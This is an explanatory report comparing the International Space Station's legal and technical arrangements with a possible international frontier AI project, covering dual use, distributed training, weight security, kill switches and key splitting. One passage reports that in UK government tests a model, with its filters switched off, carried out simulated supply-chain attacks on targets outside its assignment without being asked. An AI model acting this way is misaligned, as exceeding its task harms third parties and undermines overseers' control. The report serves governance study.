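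Canada had more reason to be uneasy, since it could not keep its robotic equipment out of military work. It negotiated a provision requiring NASA to buy it out if the two could not settle a disagreement and Canada wanted to leave. Petras still thought the undefined word could cause trouble among the Partners, especially once private companies began doing work of military value on board. But the worst likely result was a political quarrel over what was happening in one module.

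In an agreement on frontier AI, the same clause would let each government decide that its own use of a jointly developed model was peaceful. The United States or China could use the model to search foreign networks for weaknesses and call this non-aggressive. Each partner would have helped pay for a capability that another might use against it, and the damage would spread beyond the laboratory.

A stricter rule would also be harder to agree on. The Pentagon was willing to risk losing its allies over a facility it had almost no use for. It would presumably fight much harder over a model it wanted to use every day, and so would other defence ministries.

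### What the models can do

The models of 2026 have enough military value to make this a practical problem. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. Only seven months earlier, the company had released its first model at the level below, High (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

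The designation is OpenAI's own, but a public body has also tested the model. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, tampering with software or a service that its targets relied on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

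These attacks took place in simulation, and real networks may have defenders who notice an attack. The percentages depend on both the models' skill and their tendency to stray from their instructions, so they don't measure how often Astra would succeed if a government ordered it to attack. They do show that it can carry out a complicated attack without a person directing each step.

The evidence on biology is less clear. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer's assessment of its own model is weaker evidence than an independent experiment, but it still gives a government reason to ask who else would receive the weights.

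Most people who use these systems have nothing to do with weapons. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%, so the economic gains may lag behind the technology. Even so, a government that gave up control of frontier AI would lose control of a technology that much of its economy was starting to use, as it never used the station.

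### One model for every customer

A single model can serve all these customers because its training gives it general skills. A bank might use it to find flaws in the bank's software so that engineers can repair them, while an intelligence agency could use it to find the same flaws to break in. Both tasks need nearly the same knowledge of programming. Likewise, a model that can organise deliveries for a supermarket can help to organise supplies for an army.

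Military work on the station could be physically separated from civilian work. If the Pentagon had wanted secrecy, it could have paid for its own module, which one study priced at about $7 billion over 20 years. An AI developer can also put a military copy of a model in a separate data centre, but the civilian copy will still have the same underlying abilities. Developers could try to leave subjects such as virology out of the training, but they could hardly leave out programming, because many of their customers pay for it.

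In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe regard the overlap between military and civilian AI as the main obstacle to AI arms control. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to learn what its AI systems were for. Vaynman and Volpe think that governments and companies could make the two visibly different, for example by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware or carry a verifiable mark. Under their proposal, a group of leading states and companies would enforce the standard, and companies would comply to keep their access to valuable markets.

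That could help outsiders to recognise a declared military system, but a government that wanted to conceal one could run an ordinary civilian model for military purposes. The safeguards on Astra have a similar limit. They may work well to prevent members of the public from using its most dangerous abilities. But the British testers ran the model without OpenAI's filters, and a government with its own copy of the weights could do the same.

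Keeping a civil version of a frontier AI system separate from military use depends on whoever controls its safeguards. For an ordinary customer, that is the developer. Co-owners of an international AI project would need to settle which of them could turn the safeguards off and whether the others would know. The station's negotiators had a simpler task, since each government could refuse military work in the laboratory it had built.

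### Who would bear a failure

A serious accident on the station would endanger its crew most, and the main losses would fall on the programme. Outsiders face some risk too, because a large spacecraft can drop wreckage when it comes down. Russia steered Mir into the Pacific in 2001 to keep its wreckage away from people. The station's crew know the dangers of their job, and the governments that own the hardware have agreed in advance how to deal with most losses.

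Article 16 of the IGA commits the Partners not to sue one another for damage from station work, and to make their contractors and users accept the same terms. If a Russian craft accidentally damaged the European laboratory, Europe would normally bear its own loss. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, and injured people can still bring claims. Outsiders keep their rights under the international convention on damage caused by space objects. If someone makes a claim under that convention, Article 17 requires the Partners to consult promptly on how to divide the cost.

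This arrangement suits a project in which the people exposed to harm are mostly participants. An AI failure could first harm people who had never heard of the project. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that a test at one company can harm another that took no part in it. Other cases could do far more harm. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, warns that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and their victims could be anywhere.

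Partners in an AI project could promise not to sue one another, but they could not make that promise on behalf of a hospital in a country outside the project. They would need a way to compensate outsiders, and a rule for splitting the cost when several governments had paid for the model but only one was running it. Even a generous fund would be little use after a pandemic, so the partners would care much more about preventing misuse by a fellow partner than the station's Partners had to.

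Almost every country would have cause to worry about an AI project that could attack its networks, whether or not it had been invited to join, so more countries would have reason to object than did to the station. Few countries outside the station partnership had much cause to worry about how NASA ran its laboratory.

### When high stakes favour sharing

Governments do sometimes share technology that matters to them. Forethought argues that the United States shared Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation founded in 1964, because the technology was strategically important. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space. A global communications system offered the United States a quick success in a field where it was ahead, and a way to win over developing countries.

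The United States could have built the system alone. It had the technology, and the company it created to run the project raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than were available. Its allies didn't put much pressure on it to share. It still chose to work with partners, because imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, though it initially held most of the votes in the joint organisation. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

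Intelsat did not clearly separate civil from military use. Its main service carried private and government messages, and Gantt notes that in practice nobody could tell them apart. The members accepted that some of the traffic was military. In this respect Intelsat is a better precedent for AI than the station, because it shows that governments can share a dual-use system without separating out the military part.

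However, carrying another country's military messages is much less risky than giving it a tool for attacking networks. Armed forces also built separate satellite systems for their classified traffic. Above all, Intelsat became more useful to the United States as more countries joined, since each new member gave it more people to reach. Some of the value of AI grows in the same way. An American model, for instance, earns more if other countries trust it enough to buy it. But a new way into a rival's network is valuable only while the rival doesn't know about it.

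Forethought accepts that AGI would have more important military uses than communications satellites do, and that this would make the United States less willing to share. It hopes that AI might eventually monitor how partners use a model. Governments might also have less to fear from sharing if defensive abilities arrived before offensive ones. Neither development is certain enough today for a government to base a treaty on it.

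Its more immediate answer is to restrict membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries already share secrets, so they might be able to share a model with military uses. But that group would leave out Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose chip industries the United States depends on. Forethought suggests that countries outside the group could join with more limited access. They would have to decide whether a restricted version of the model was worth their cooperation.

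## Can frontier AI be built from national contributions?

Each Partner could build its part of the station at home because the agencies had agreed how the parts would connect. Engineers call these connections, such as a hatch, a power supply or the format of a computer message, interfaces. Under NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), the two agencies signed documents that controlled the interfaces between European hardware and the rest of the station, and any change had to go through a board that NASA chaired. ESA could appeal against the board's decisions and did not have to apply them to its own elements during the appeal.

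A joint AI project could copy this arrangement only if countries could make parts of an AI system separately and then fit them together.

### Hardware in exchange for use

A Partner that supplied hardware received use of the station in return. Article 9 of the IGA distinguishes user elements, such as laboratories, from infrastructure, such as Canada's robotic equipment. A Partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the Partners whose infrastructure supports it. Europe therefore kept 51% of the use of its own laboratory. The United States received 46.7%, and Canada, which supplied no laboratory, received 2.3%.

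The agencies treated electricity and crew time in much the same way. They set aside what the station needed to keep running and divided the rest. Russia kept its own laboratories and almost everything its own infrastructure produced, so these shares apply to the other four Partners:

| Partner | US laboratories | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory | Electricity and crew time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
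| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | – | – | 51% | 12.8% |
| Europe | – | 51% | – | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the last column also determine how the four Partners split the cost of operating their whole side of the station. NASA and ESA based the shares on the infrastructure each Partner provided, but also took account of NASA's work in managing the programme and fitting the parts together, so the United States received some of its laboratory space in return for that work.

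A Partner can sell or barter any of its share. Europe made one such deal before it had a laboratory in orbit, because its scientists wanted to start work early. In the U.S. Department of State's *Space Station Memorandum of Understanding* (1997), NASA promised ESA half the experiment space in one rack of the American laboratory for two years, and room equal to up to four storage lockers elsewhere in American research equipment. It also promised ESA half of one site on the outside of the station for three years, and two space shuttle flights for its astronauts.

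In return, ESA supplied a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling experiments), three freezers that could reach −80°C, a device for pointing scientific instruments, and software for managing the station's data. Each agency covered its own costs. NASA would own the equipment once it passed its checks in orbit, and would let the other Partners use the glovebox and freezers when American experiments did not need them.

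NASA and ESA did not need to put a price on a freezer or a shuttle seat, because both knew exactly what they were exchanging, including the delivery dates and the ten years that the freezers had to last. NASA also gave ESA access to simulators so that ESA could check the fit before launch.

### The Russian module that America owned

The United States did not build everything it contributed to the station. The Russian company Khrunichev built the first module, Zarya, in Moscow, and Russia launched it, but NASA describes it as American-funded and a US component. NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) lists Zarya among NASA's elements, and its schedule calls the module the first "NASA-provided" element, to be "launched by RSA", the Russian agency.

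Khrunichev was a subcontractor. It had signed the contract with the American company Lockheed in 1994, and Boeing took it over a year later, according to ILS's *Khrunichev and Boeing extend cooperation*. More than twenty years later, Khrunichev was still negotiating with Boeing over contracts to keep the module working from 2021 to 2024. The United States had bought the module but still needed the people who knew how to maintain it.

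A country could own part of the International Space Station without having the skill to build that part. Similarly, a government with money but no AI industry could pay an American company to build a data centre, which the government would then own.

### Why a model has no modules

A government could not buy a piece of the model itself in this way, because its weights are trained together. At each training step, the model predicts a batch of text and the software measures the error. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected that error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The right change for one weight depends on the values of the others.

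A model with only two weights shows the difficulty. Suppose it multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second, and it is trained to turn 1 into 6. A team in Canada might finish with the weights 2 and 3, while a team in Japan finishes with 1 and 6. Both models work, but combining Canada's first weight with Japan's second gives 12, and combining Japan's first with Canada's second gives 3. It is also impossible to say how much each of Canada's weights contributed to its correct answer.

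A frontier model has the same problem, with perhaps a trillion weights. Its internal connections form during training, so engineers cannot specify them in advance and have each country build a part to match. If Japan supplied a tenth of the training text, that text would change weights throughout the model, and later training steps would change them again, so nobody could identify a Japanese tenth of the finished model.

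Developers can split a model across machines, often by giving each machine a few of the model's layers, the stages through which the model processes an input. *Agora* (2026), a training system, does this over the internet on computers that belong to many different people. But each layer learns from all the text that passes through the model, so each owner stores a part that everyone else has helped to make.

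### What countries could supply

Countries could still contribute the inputs to training. Data centres are the nearest equivalent to station elements, because a government can build and own one on its territory and connect it to the others by an agreed method. The interfaces are also clear. In *Agora*, for instance, each machine interacts with the training run only through defined rules for joining, exchanging results and recovering from failures.

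Electricity and land are good reasons to build in several countries. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, works out how a developer could spread one training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run would need 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power station can produce. No place in Epoch AI's survey had more than about 0.8 gigawatts to spare, so a developer using only one site would have to build a great deal of new generating capacity there.

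Nobody has planned such a run across 23 countries, but the costs show roughly what each host would be paying for. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of Nvidia chips to fill them another $150 billion. An average site would need about $4 billion of construction and $6.5 billion of racks. Governments liked to spend their space station contributions on their own industries. Here, more than 60% of the money would go to Nvidia, an American company, and few countries have a chip industry that could replace it.

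Individual countries can also contribute data, which may not have to leave their borders. The governance paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that some training methods still work well when each site uses a different kind of data. Japan could keep medical records in a Japanese data centre, train on them there, and send only the resulting changes in the model's weights. But it would have trouble withdrawing the contribution later, because deleting the records would not remove what the model had learned from them.

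Staff and algorithms are even harder to keep separate. A country can send researchers to a joint laboratory, as the station agencies exchanged liaison staff, and later bring them home, but by then they and their colleagues will have learned from each other. A country can easily contribute an algorithm but cannot take it back. Sites that train copies of the same model also need its design, so a government that supplied the design could not keep it secret from them.

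### Training one model in several places

If each country hosts a data centre, the centres have to keep their work consistent. In the simplest method, every centre has a full copy of the model. Each centre processes part of a batch of training data, then exchanges the resulting changes with the others so that every copy receives the same update.

Whether this is practical depends on how long the exchange takes. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. Two sites joined by a link that carries 100 gigabits per second in each direction would need 160 seconds for one full exchange. If they made this exchange after every 10-second training step, their machines would be idle about 94% of the time.

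A much faster link would solve the problem. To cut the wait to half a second, the two sites would need 32 terabits per second, about a sixth of the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Larger models need faster links, and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run, which would train a model with 72 trillion weights, would need links about 30 times faster than MAREA. Epoch AI estimates that building such links on land, with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre and its equipment, would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A project with sites in North America, Europe and Japan would have to carry the same traffic under oceans.

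The alternative is to exchange less often. If the two sites in the example exchange once every 500 steps, they work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so they are idle about 3% of the time. A 100-day run would need about 1,700 exchanges.

Letting the sites work alone for so long makes their copies drift apart, and a method called DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training) deals with this. All the sites start from the same weights. Each trains its own copy on its own data for an agreed number of steps, and the software then averages how far the copies have moved. In the notation of Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), slightly simplified, with *M* sites, shared starting weights *θ* and weights *θ<sub>m</sub>* at site *m* after its separate steps, the averaged change is

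Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θ<sub>m</sub>*)

The software uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result. If one weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the American copy and 0.52 in the Japanese one, plain averaging makes it 0.54. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which its inventors found works much better than plain averaging. After a few thousand rounds, no one could separate the American contribution from the Japanese one.

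Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the method's inventors could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites, and eight sites would need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to get the same result. If the project already cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the extra computing needed to give each of eight governments a site would be very expensive.

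The penalty for distributed training may be smaller for large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites evidence that such methods improve as models grow and beat ordinary training in some settings. The two accounts draw on the same experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025), in which the penalty depended on the size of the model and the number of sites. Assuming either figure for a frontier model would be unwise until someone has trained one this way.

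Later versions reduce the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one fragment of the model at a time while training continues. In Google's decoupled version, the sites no longer wait for one another. A central computer combines updates from whichever sites are ready and sends out the result. A site that has stopped can catch up when it returns.

Google's researchers tested this by simulating 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. As a single group, the chips did useful work only 40% of the time, even when the system could keep running on the remaining chips after a failure. When split into 16 groups, they did useful work 86% of the time. The researchers used only thousands of real chips, so the result at full scale is an estimate.

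This resilience means the project would survive a power cut in one country, but it also means that a government could not stop the project by switching off its data centre. The site would add computing capacity, but unlike a space station module that the other partners cannot do without, it would not be essential. Some country would also have to host the central computer, which controls when the updates are combined and how much weight each one gets.

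Part of Google's method could help with accounting, however. The method gives a site more influence over each combined update if it has processed more text since the previous update. A joint project could keep similar records and credit each country for the computing it had done. This credit would be based on the country's contribution, as was the 2.3% share that the station's Partners gave Canada for its robotic equipment.

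### How far distributed training has got

Most public examples of training over the internet come from small companies that combine borrowed or volunteered computers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed three of the largest. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion weights, and Nous Research's Consilience had 40 billion. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4, which xAI released that year.

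Two larger or more ambitious efforts followed in 2026. In March, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a model of 72 billion weights that anyone with suitable machines could help to train. Its developers say the training run was substantially larger than any earlier one of this kind, and that the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. One of those models was LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released almost three years earlier, in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the network behind Covenant had about 1/300 of the computing power of a frontier data centre at the end of 2025.

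In July *Agora* reported a training run with 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics chips. Over 40 days they trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and its progress closely matched that of a comparison model trained in one place. Developers usually estimate the computing for a training run as six operations per weight per token, which gives about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for this one. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, still the largest run with a known size, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, nearly 20,000 times as many.

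Training runs carried out over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI sees no technical barrier to much larger internet runs, but it doubts they will catch up because volunteers and small companies would struggle to collect enough chips.

Governments, by contrast, could pay for proper data centres with dedicated links, so the experience of large companies is better evidence for them. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training a model of 340 billion weights in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a way to train models of more than 100 billion weights over slow connections. This work suggests that training a frontier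 model across several countries is achievable, though none of these examples did so.

Companies would still rather use one large site if they can get enough electricity for it. Extra sites mean more permits, more equipment that can fail and more complicated software. They would also be a poor choice if a future training method needed much more communication between sites. An international project might accept these drawbacks so that each member could have a data centre, but it would be giving up computing power for political reasons.

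One part of training is much easier to spread across sites. After a model has learned from text, developers often have it attempt many problems, score the attempts and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Different sites can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send them to a central site for scoring and training. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the weights. As this kind of training grows, countries could do more of the work without fast links between them.

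### Experts and add-ons

Some AI systems do have internal divisions. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Epoch AI mentions experiments that place different experts on different machines. Despite their name, the experts may not correspond to fields that could be assigned to different countries' laboratories. When developers train them together, the training process divides the work in whatever way reduces errors, which need not match any subject that a person would recognise.

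A project could divide the work more cleanly by giving each country the same base model, letting it train an expert on its own data, and then adding a router to choose among the experts. Or it could keep the base model fixed and let each country train an add-on, a much smaller set of extra weights that adapts the model to a particular task. In the two-weight example, Canada would announce that its weight was 2 and promise not to change it, so Japan could work out that its own weight should be 3.

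Japan would now have a finished part it made itself, such as an add-on for Japanese law. The other members could test it before accepting it. Japan could barter it for computing time, much as ESA bartered its freezers, and the project could count how often people used it.

But someone still has to train the base model, which would account for most of the cost and ability. The Japanese add-on would be useless without the base model, which would still work on its own. The European laboratory also depended on American electricity, but the Americans could not copy the laboratory and return the original. They could copy an add-on in minutes if they had access to it.

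Add-ons also have a short life. Each is trained to fit a particular base model and will generally not fit the next one, so Japan would have to train its add-on again whenever the base model was replaced. AI developers now replace their leading models several times a year. ESA could design a freezer for ten years of use on the station because the rack around it would stay the same.

Another disadvantage of training experts separately is that they cannot learn from one another. Skill in programming may help a model reason about chemistry, for example, and a project that divided these subjects between countries could lose some of that benefit. Training the experts jointly afterward might recover it, but the more joint training the project did, the less each expert would belong to the country that made it. The add-on is therefore a fair match for ESA's glovebox, which sat inside somebody else's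 laboratory, but not for the laboratory itself.

### Dividing the use instead

Running a finished model is far easier to divide among countries than training it. A data centre in Canada can run the model without waiting for one in Japan, and each can add chips when needed. An hour of chip time is also much like an hour of astronaut time, because countries can count it and only one of them can use it.

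The station's rules for electricity and crew time would therefore carry over quite well. The members could set aside enough computing for training and safety tests, just as the station reserves what it needs to keep running. They could then share out the rest without having to decide which part of the model belonged to which country. Suppose Norway supplied a data centre and cheap hydroelectric power, and received 5% of the remaining chip time. It could use some of that for its hospitals and sell the rest to Canada.

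Money is even easier to divide, although the station's Partners tried to avoid paying one another. An AI project would probably need a common fund, because much of its spending would go to a few chip companies no matter where the data centres were. Some parliaments would dislike this because they could not tell voters that all the money was spent at home.

The members could also divide access rights more finely than by chip time. One country might be allowed to adapt the model for its own companies, while another could only send it questions. Members could trade these rights, or grant more of them to a country that contributed more.

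A trained model cannot be divided into usable shares the way the station's spare electricity can. Europe could put 8.3% of that electricity to use, but a member holding 8.3% of a model's weights could not use the model without a complete copy of its own or the cooperation of whoever holds the rest.

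## Can each partner keep control of its own part?

A government that added a laboratory to the station kept ownership and control of it. Under Article 5 of the IGA, each Partner enters the elements it provides in its own register of space objects and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them. It also keeps jurisdiction over its own citizens on board, whichever module they are in. Article 6 makes each Partner the owner of its elements. A Partner can sell an element to another Partner after telling the rest, but it needs their agreement to sell to anyone outside the partnership.

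The negotiators decided to treat the station as a set of connected space objects, so the Russian-built Zarya belongs on the American register because NASA provided it. Zhukov (1999), in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, explains that they could instead have treated the station as one object, which a single government would have registered.

Zhukov takes "control" to mean the work of a ground command centre, which steers a spacecraft, keeps it running and directs its crew. In that sense, a Partner can control its module without keeping foreigners out. A Russian cosmonaut can enter the European laboratory, but ESA is still responsible for operating it.

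National law is divided in the same way. For patent purposes, Article 21 treats an invention made in the Japanese laboratory as made in Japan, even if the inventor is American. If a crew member commits a crime, Article 22 gives that person's own country the first right to prosecute. Another country whose citizen or module was harmed must first consult the crew member's country, and can prosecute only if that country agrees or fails to promise to send the case to its own prosecutors.

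The Partners linked each of the station's modules and each person aboard to a country, so that the country's existing law could apply. They did not write a new body of law for the station, as *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)* (Farand, 1999) points out. They needed these links because the station is in nobody's territory, which also meant that no Partner hosted the others' property. A data centre, by contrast, always has a host country, whose police can enter it.

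### What the Partners had to tell one another

Article 19 separates the interface and safety data that the agencies share freely from the design data that they can restrict. To attach Japan's laboratory to an American module, for example, NASA needs to know the size of the hatch, how much power the laboratory will use, how much heat it will give off and whether anything inside could burn or poison the air. It does not need design data such as how a Japanese factory welded the hull.

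A partner has to provide data only if both sides consider the transfer necessary, and no government has to break its own export laws to do so. If NASA needed a restricted Japanese drawing to investigate a faulty valve, for example, it could show the drawing to its contractors but would need Japan's written permission to show it to anyone else. The American government would have to take all necessary steps to enforce that restriction, even after leaving the partnership. Companies that exchange data directly remain subject to ordinary national law.

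The United States and Russia could therefore judge each other's hardware largely by how it worked where the two sides' equipment connected, without seeing the designs. Misusing a drawing would also have done limited damage, because a country would still have needed the factories and skilled workers to build the hardware. Canada is the main exception, because if it leaves, it must give the United States the drawings, software, spare parts and tools needed to operate Canada's robotic equipment.

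The separation is legal and technical, but it was never complete. Farand explains that Russia and the other Partners settle accounts only for what crosses between their two sides, but that they also insisted on a single integrated station. The segments share power and thrusters, and a fire in one module could endanger everyone.

### Why a copy is as good as the original

To take another partner's laboratory, a partner would have to detach it from the space station, and everyone would notice. But a 2-terabyte file of an AI model's weights can be copied in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so its owner may never learn of it.

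*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the copy can give away some of the methods used to make the product, as well as the product itself.

A restriction like Article 19's would be hard to enforce in an AI project. A country that left could promise to delete its copy of the model, but the others could not search every disk it owned. They might suspect a secret copy if the country's companies suddenly offered a very similar model, but they might see no sign of one if only its intelligence service used it.

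Know-how is even harder to control. The RAND researchers, who consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways AI methods can leak, point out that these methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to explain over the telephone, so researchers returning from a joint laboratory would take them home without copying anything.

A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to apply it. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend telling employees only what they need to know, and expect limits on travel and communication at the highest levels of protection. A joint project could adopt such rules, but some governments would join partly so that their researchers could learn how the whole system works.

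### Data centres in several countries

Proposals for international AI projects include several substitutes for the partners' ownership of station modules. The simplest is to divide the data centres among the members. Forethought proposes putting half of them outside the United States. The other members would then still have machines of their own if the American government took over the American sites.

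However, under Forethought's draft treaty, a new organisation would own the models. Europe's part of the space station shows one difficulty with this. ESA registers the European laboratory, but it is not a state and has no jurisdiction of its own, so Zhukov concluded that eleven governments would each have jurisdiction over it. An AI organisation would have no police or courts either. If a host country seized a data centre, the organisation might have to ask that country's courts to return it.

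Spreading the sites also makes theft easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead proposes keeping the weights in a small number of buildings, perhaps only the data centre where they were trained and a few others. Outsiders could then monitor how people used the model, if they could also verify that those buildings were secure.

The strictest security might rule out joint training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, requires each set of machines with access to the weights to stay inside a single building. Anything too large for the restricted outgoing connection has to leave on encrypted disks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link could be safe enough to replace the disks, and they say training across several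 sites may be infeasible.

They mention a speculative way round this, which is for the sites to exchange updates by disk once a day during the later stage of training, when a model learns from its own attempts at problems. With a step every 10 seconds, as in the earlier two-site example, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo's inventors found little loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. The later stage may tolerate longer gaps, but a project would have to test this before building data centres that rely on daily deliveries of disks between places as far apart as Ottawa and Tokyo.

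### Who can switch it off?

Forethought's plan does not specify whether one leader acting alone could use the data centres' kill switches. If one leader could, a single government could halt everyone's work over an unrelated quarrel. Requiring several leaders to agree would prevent this but might make a shutdown too slow in an emergency.

A host country could defeat a simple off switch by cutting the cable that carries the order to stop. A better design would let the chips run only while they kept receiving fresh permission, perhaps once a week, so that cutting the cable would shut them down. The chips would have to check the permission themselves, because the host could alter any separate computer that checked it for them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American government project explore controls of this general kind, built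 into chips, and work with other countries on common standards.

Shutting down a data centre does not disable copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. If the United States had already copied the weights to a military data centre outside the project, closing the project's own sites would not stop it from using them. The shutdown would mainly hurt the other members, who would lose the only machines on which they could run the model.

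### Splitting the key

Encryption offers some protection against such copying. The project could store encrypted weights in every member's capital and divide the key so that no government had all of it.

The simplest kind of secret sharing splits a secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses this method for a related purpose. Neither share reveals anything alone, but both holders have to cooperate to recover the secret, and it is lost if either share is lost. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, needs only a set number of the holders to cooperate.

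Suppose that the key is 7 and that any two of three governments should be able to recover it. A computer draws a line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each government one point on it:

- Canada gets *x* = 1, *y* = 10.
- Japan gets *x* = 2, *y* = 13.
- Germany gets *x* = 3, *y* = 16.

Canada and Japan can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so at *x* = 0 it must have been at 7. Canada alone learns nothing, because lines through its one point can start at any height. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

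Forethought's plan has nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Instead of a line, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to fix:

*y* = *k* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>

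Here *k* is the key, and the computer chooses the five numbers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub> at random. If five governments pooled their points, every possible key would still be equally likely. Any four governments can therefore block decryption by refusing to take part, since only five would remain.

| Founding members acting together | Shares | Can they decrypt? | Can they block the rest? |
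|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | No | No |
| The four chip-supply countries | 4 | No | Yes |
| The Five Eyes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The Five Eyes would be one member short of the six needed. The United States might object more to the last row. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 do not include it, so its partners could open the weights against its wishes even though it would have most of the votes in the project. It could insist on a second layer of encryption with its own key, but then it alone could block the other eight.

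Forethought proposes the arrangement only "if technically feasible". Splitting a key is easy with mathematics that is decades old. The difficulty comes when six governments agree to use the key, because they have to combine their shares on some machine. Whoever controls that machine could keep the rebuilt key or the decrypted weights, and the other members could then no longer block use of the weights by withholding their shares.

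### The model has to run somewhere

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. A busy model would therefore have its decrypted weights in the memory of a great many chips all day, in buildings that soldiers could enter. Forethought wants encryption to guard against an American takeover once AGI exists, but by then the model would probably be running in the data centres that the United States seized.

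Cryptographers have ways to calculate with numbers that nobody involved can see. In the method that *SecureRouter* describes, two computers each hold a share of every number. They can add shared numbers without any communication, because each simply adds its own shares. To multiply two shared numbers, *x* and *y*, they use shares of random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*, which they prepare beforehand. They reveal to each other only *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and then calculate shares of

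*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

In principle, Canada and Japan could run a model this way without either of them having its weights. But their computers would have to exchange data to do the multiplications, and a frontier model performs an enormous number of these for every word it writes. The method also assumes that both sides follow the procedure, even if they are curious about each other's secrets, but members of an AI project would worry about a government that broke the rules.

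Some other encrypted systems, such as *Cerium* (2025), hide a user's questions from the server but leave the model's weights readable to it. A member could use such a system to hide its questions from the host country, but it would not stop the host from taking the model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which each participant runs only some of the model's layers and the system keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers. In the two-weight model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, the system could double the first weight to 4 and halve the second to 1.5, and the model would still multiply its input by 6. But a spy who copied the first weight before the change and the second after it would have 2 and 1.5, which multiply the input by 3.

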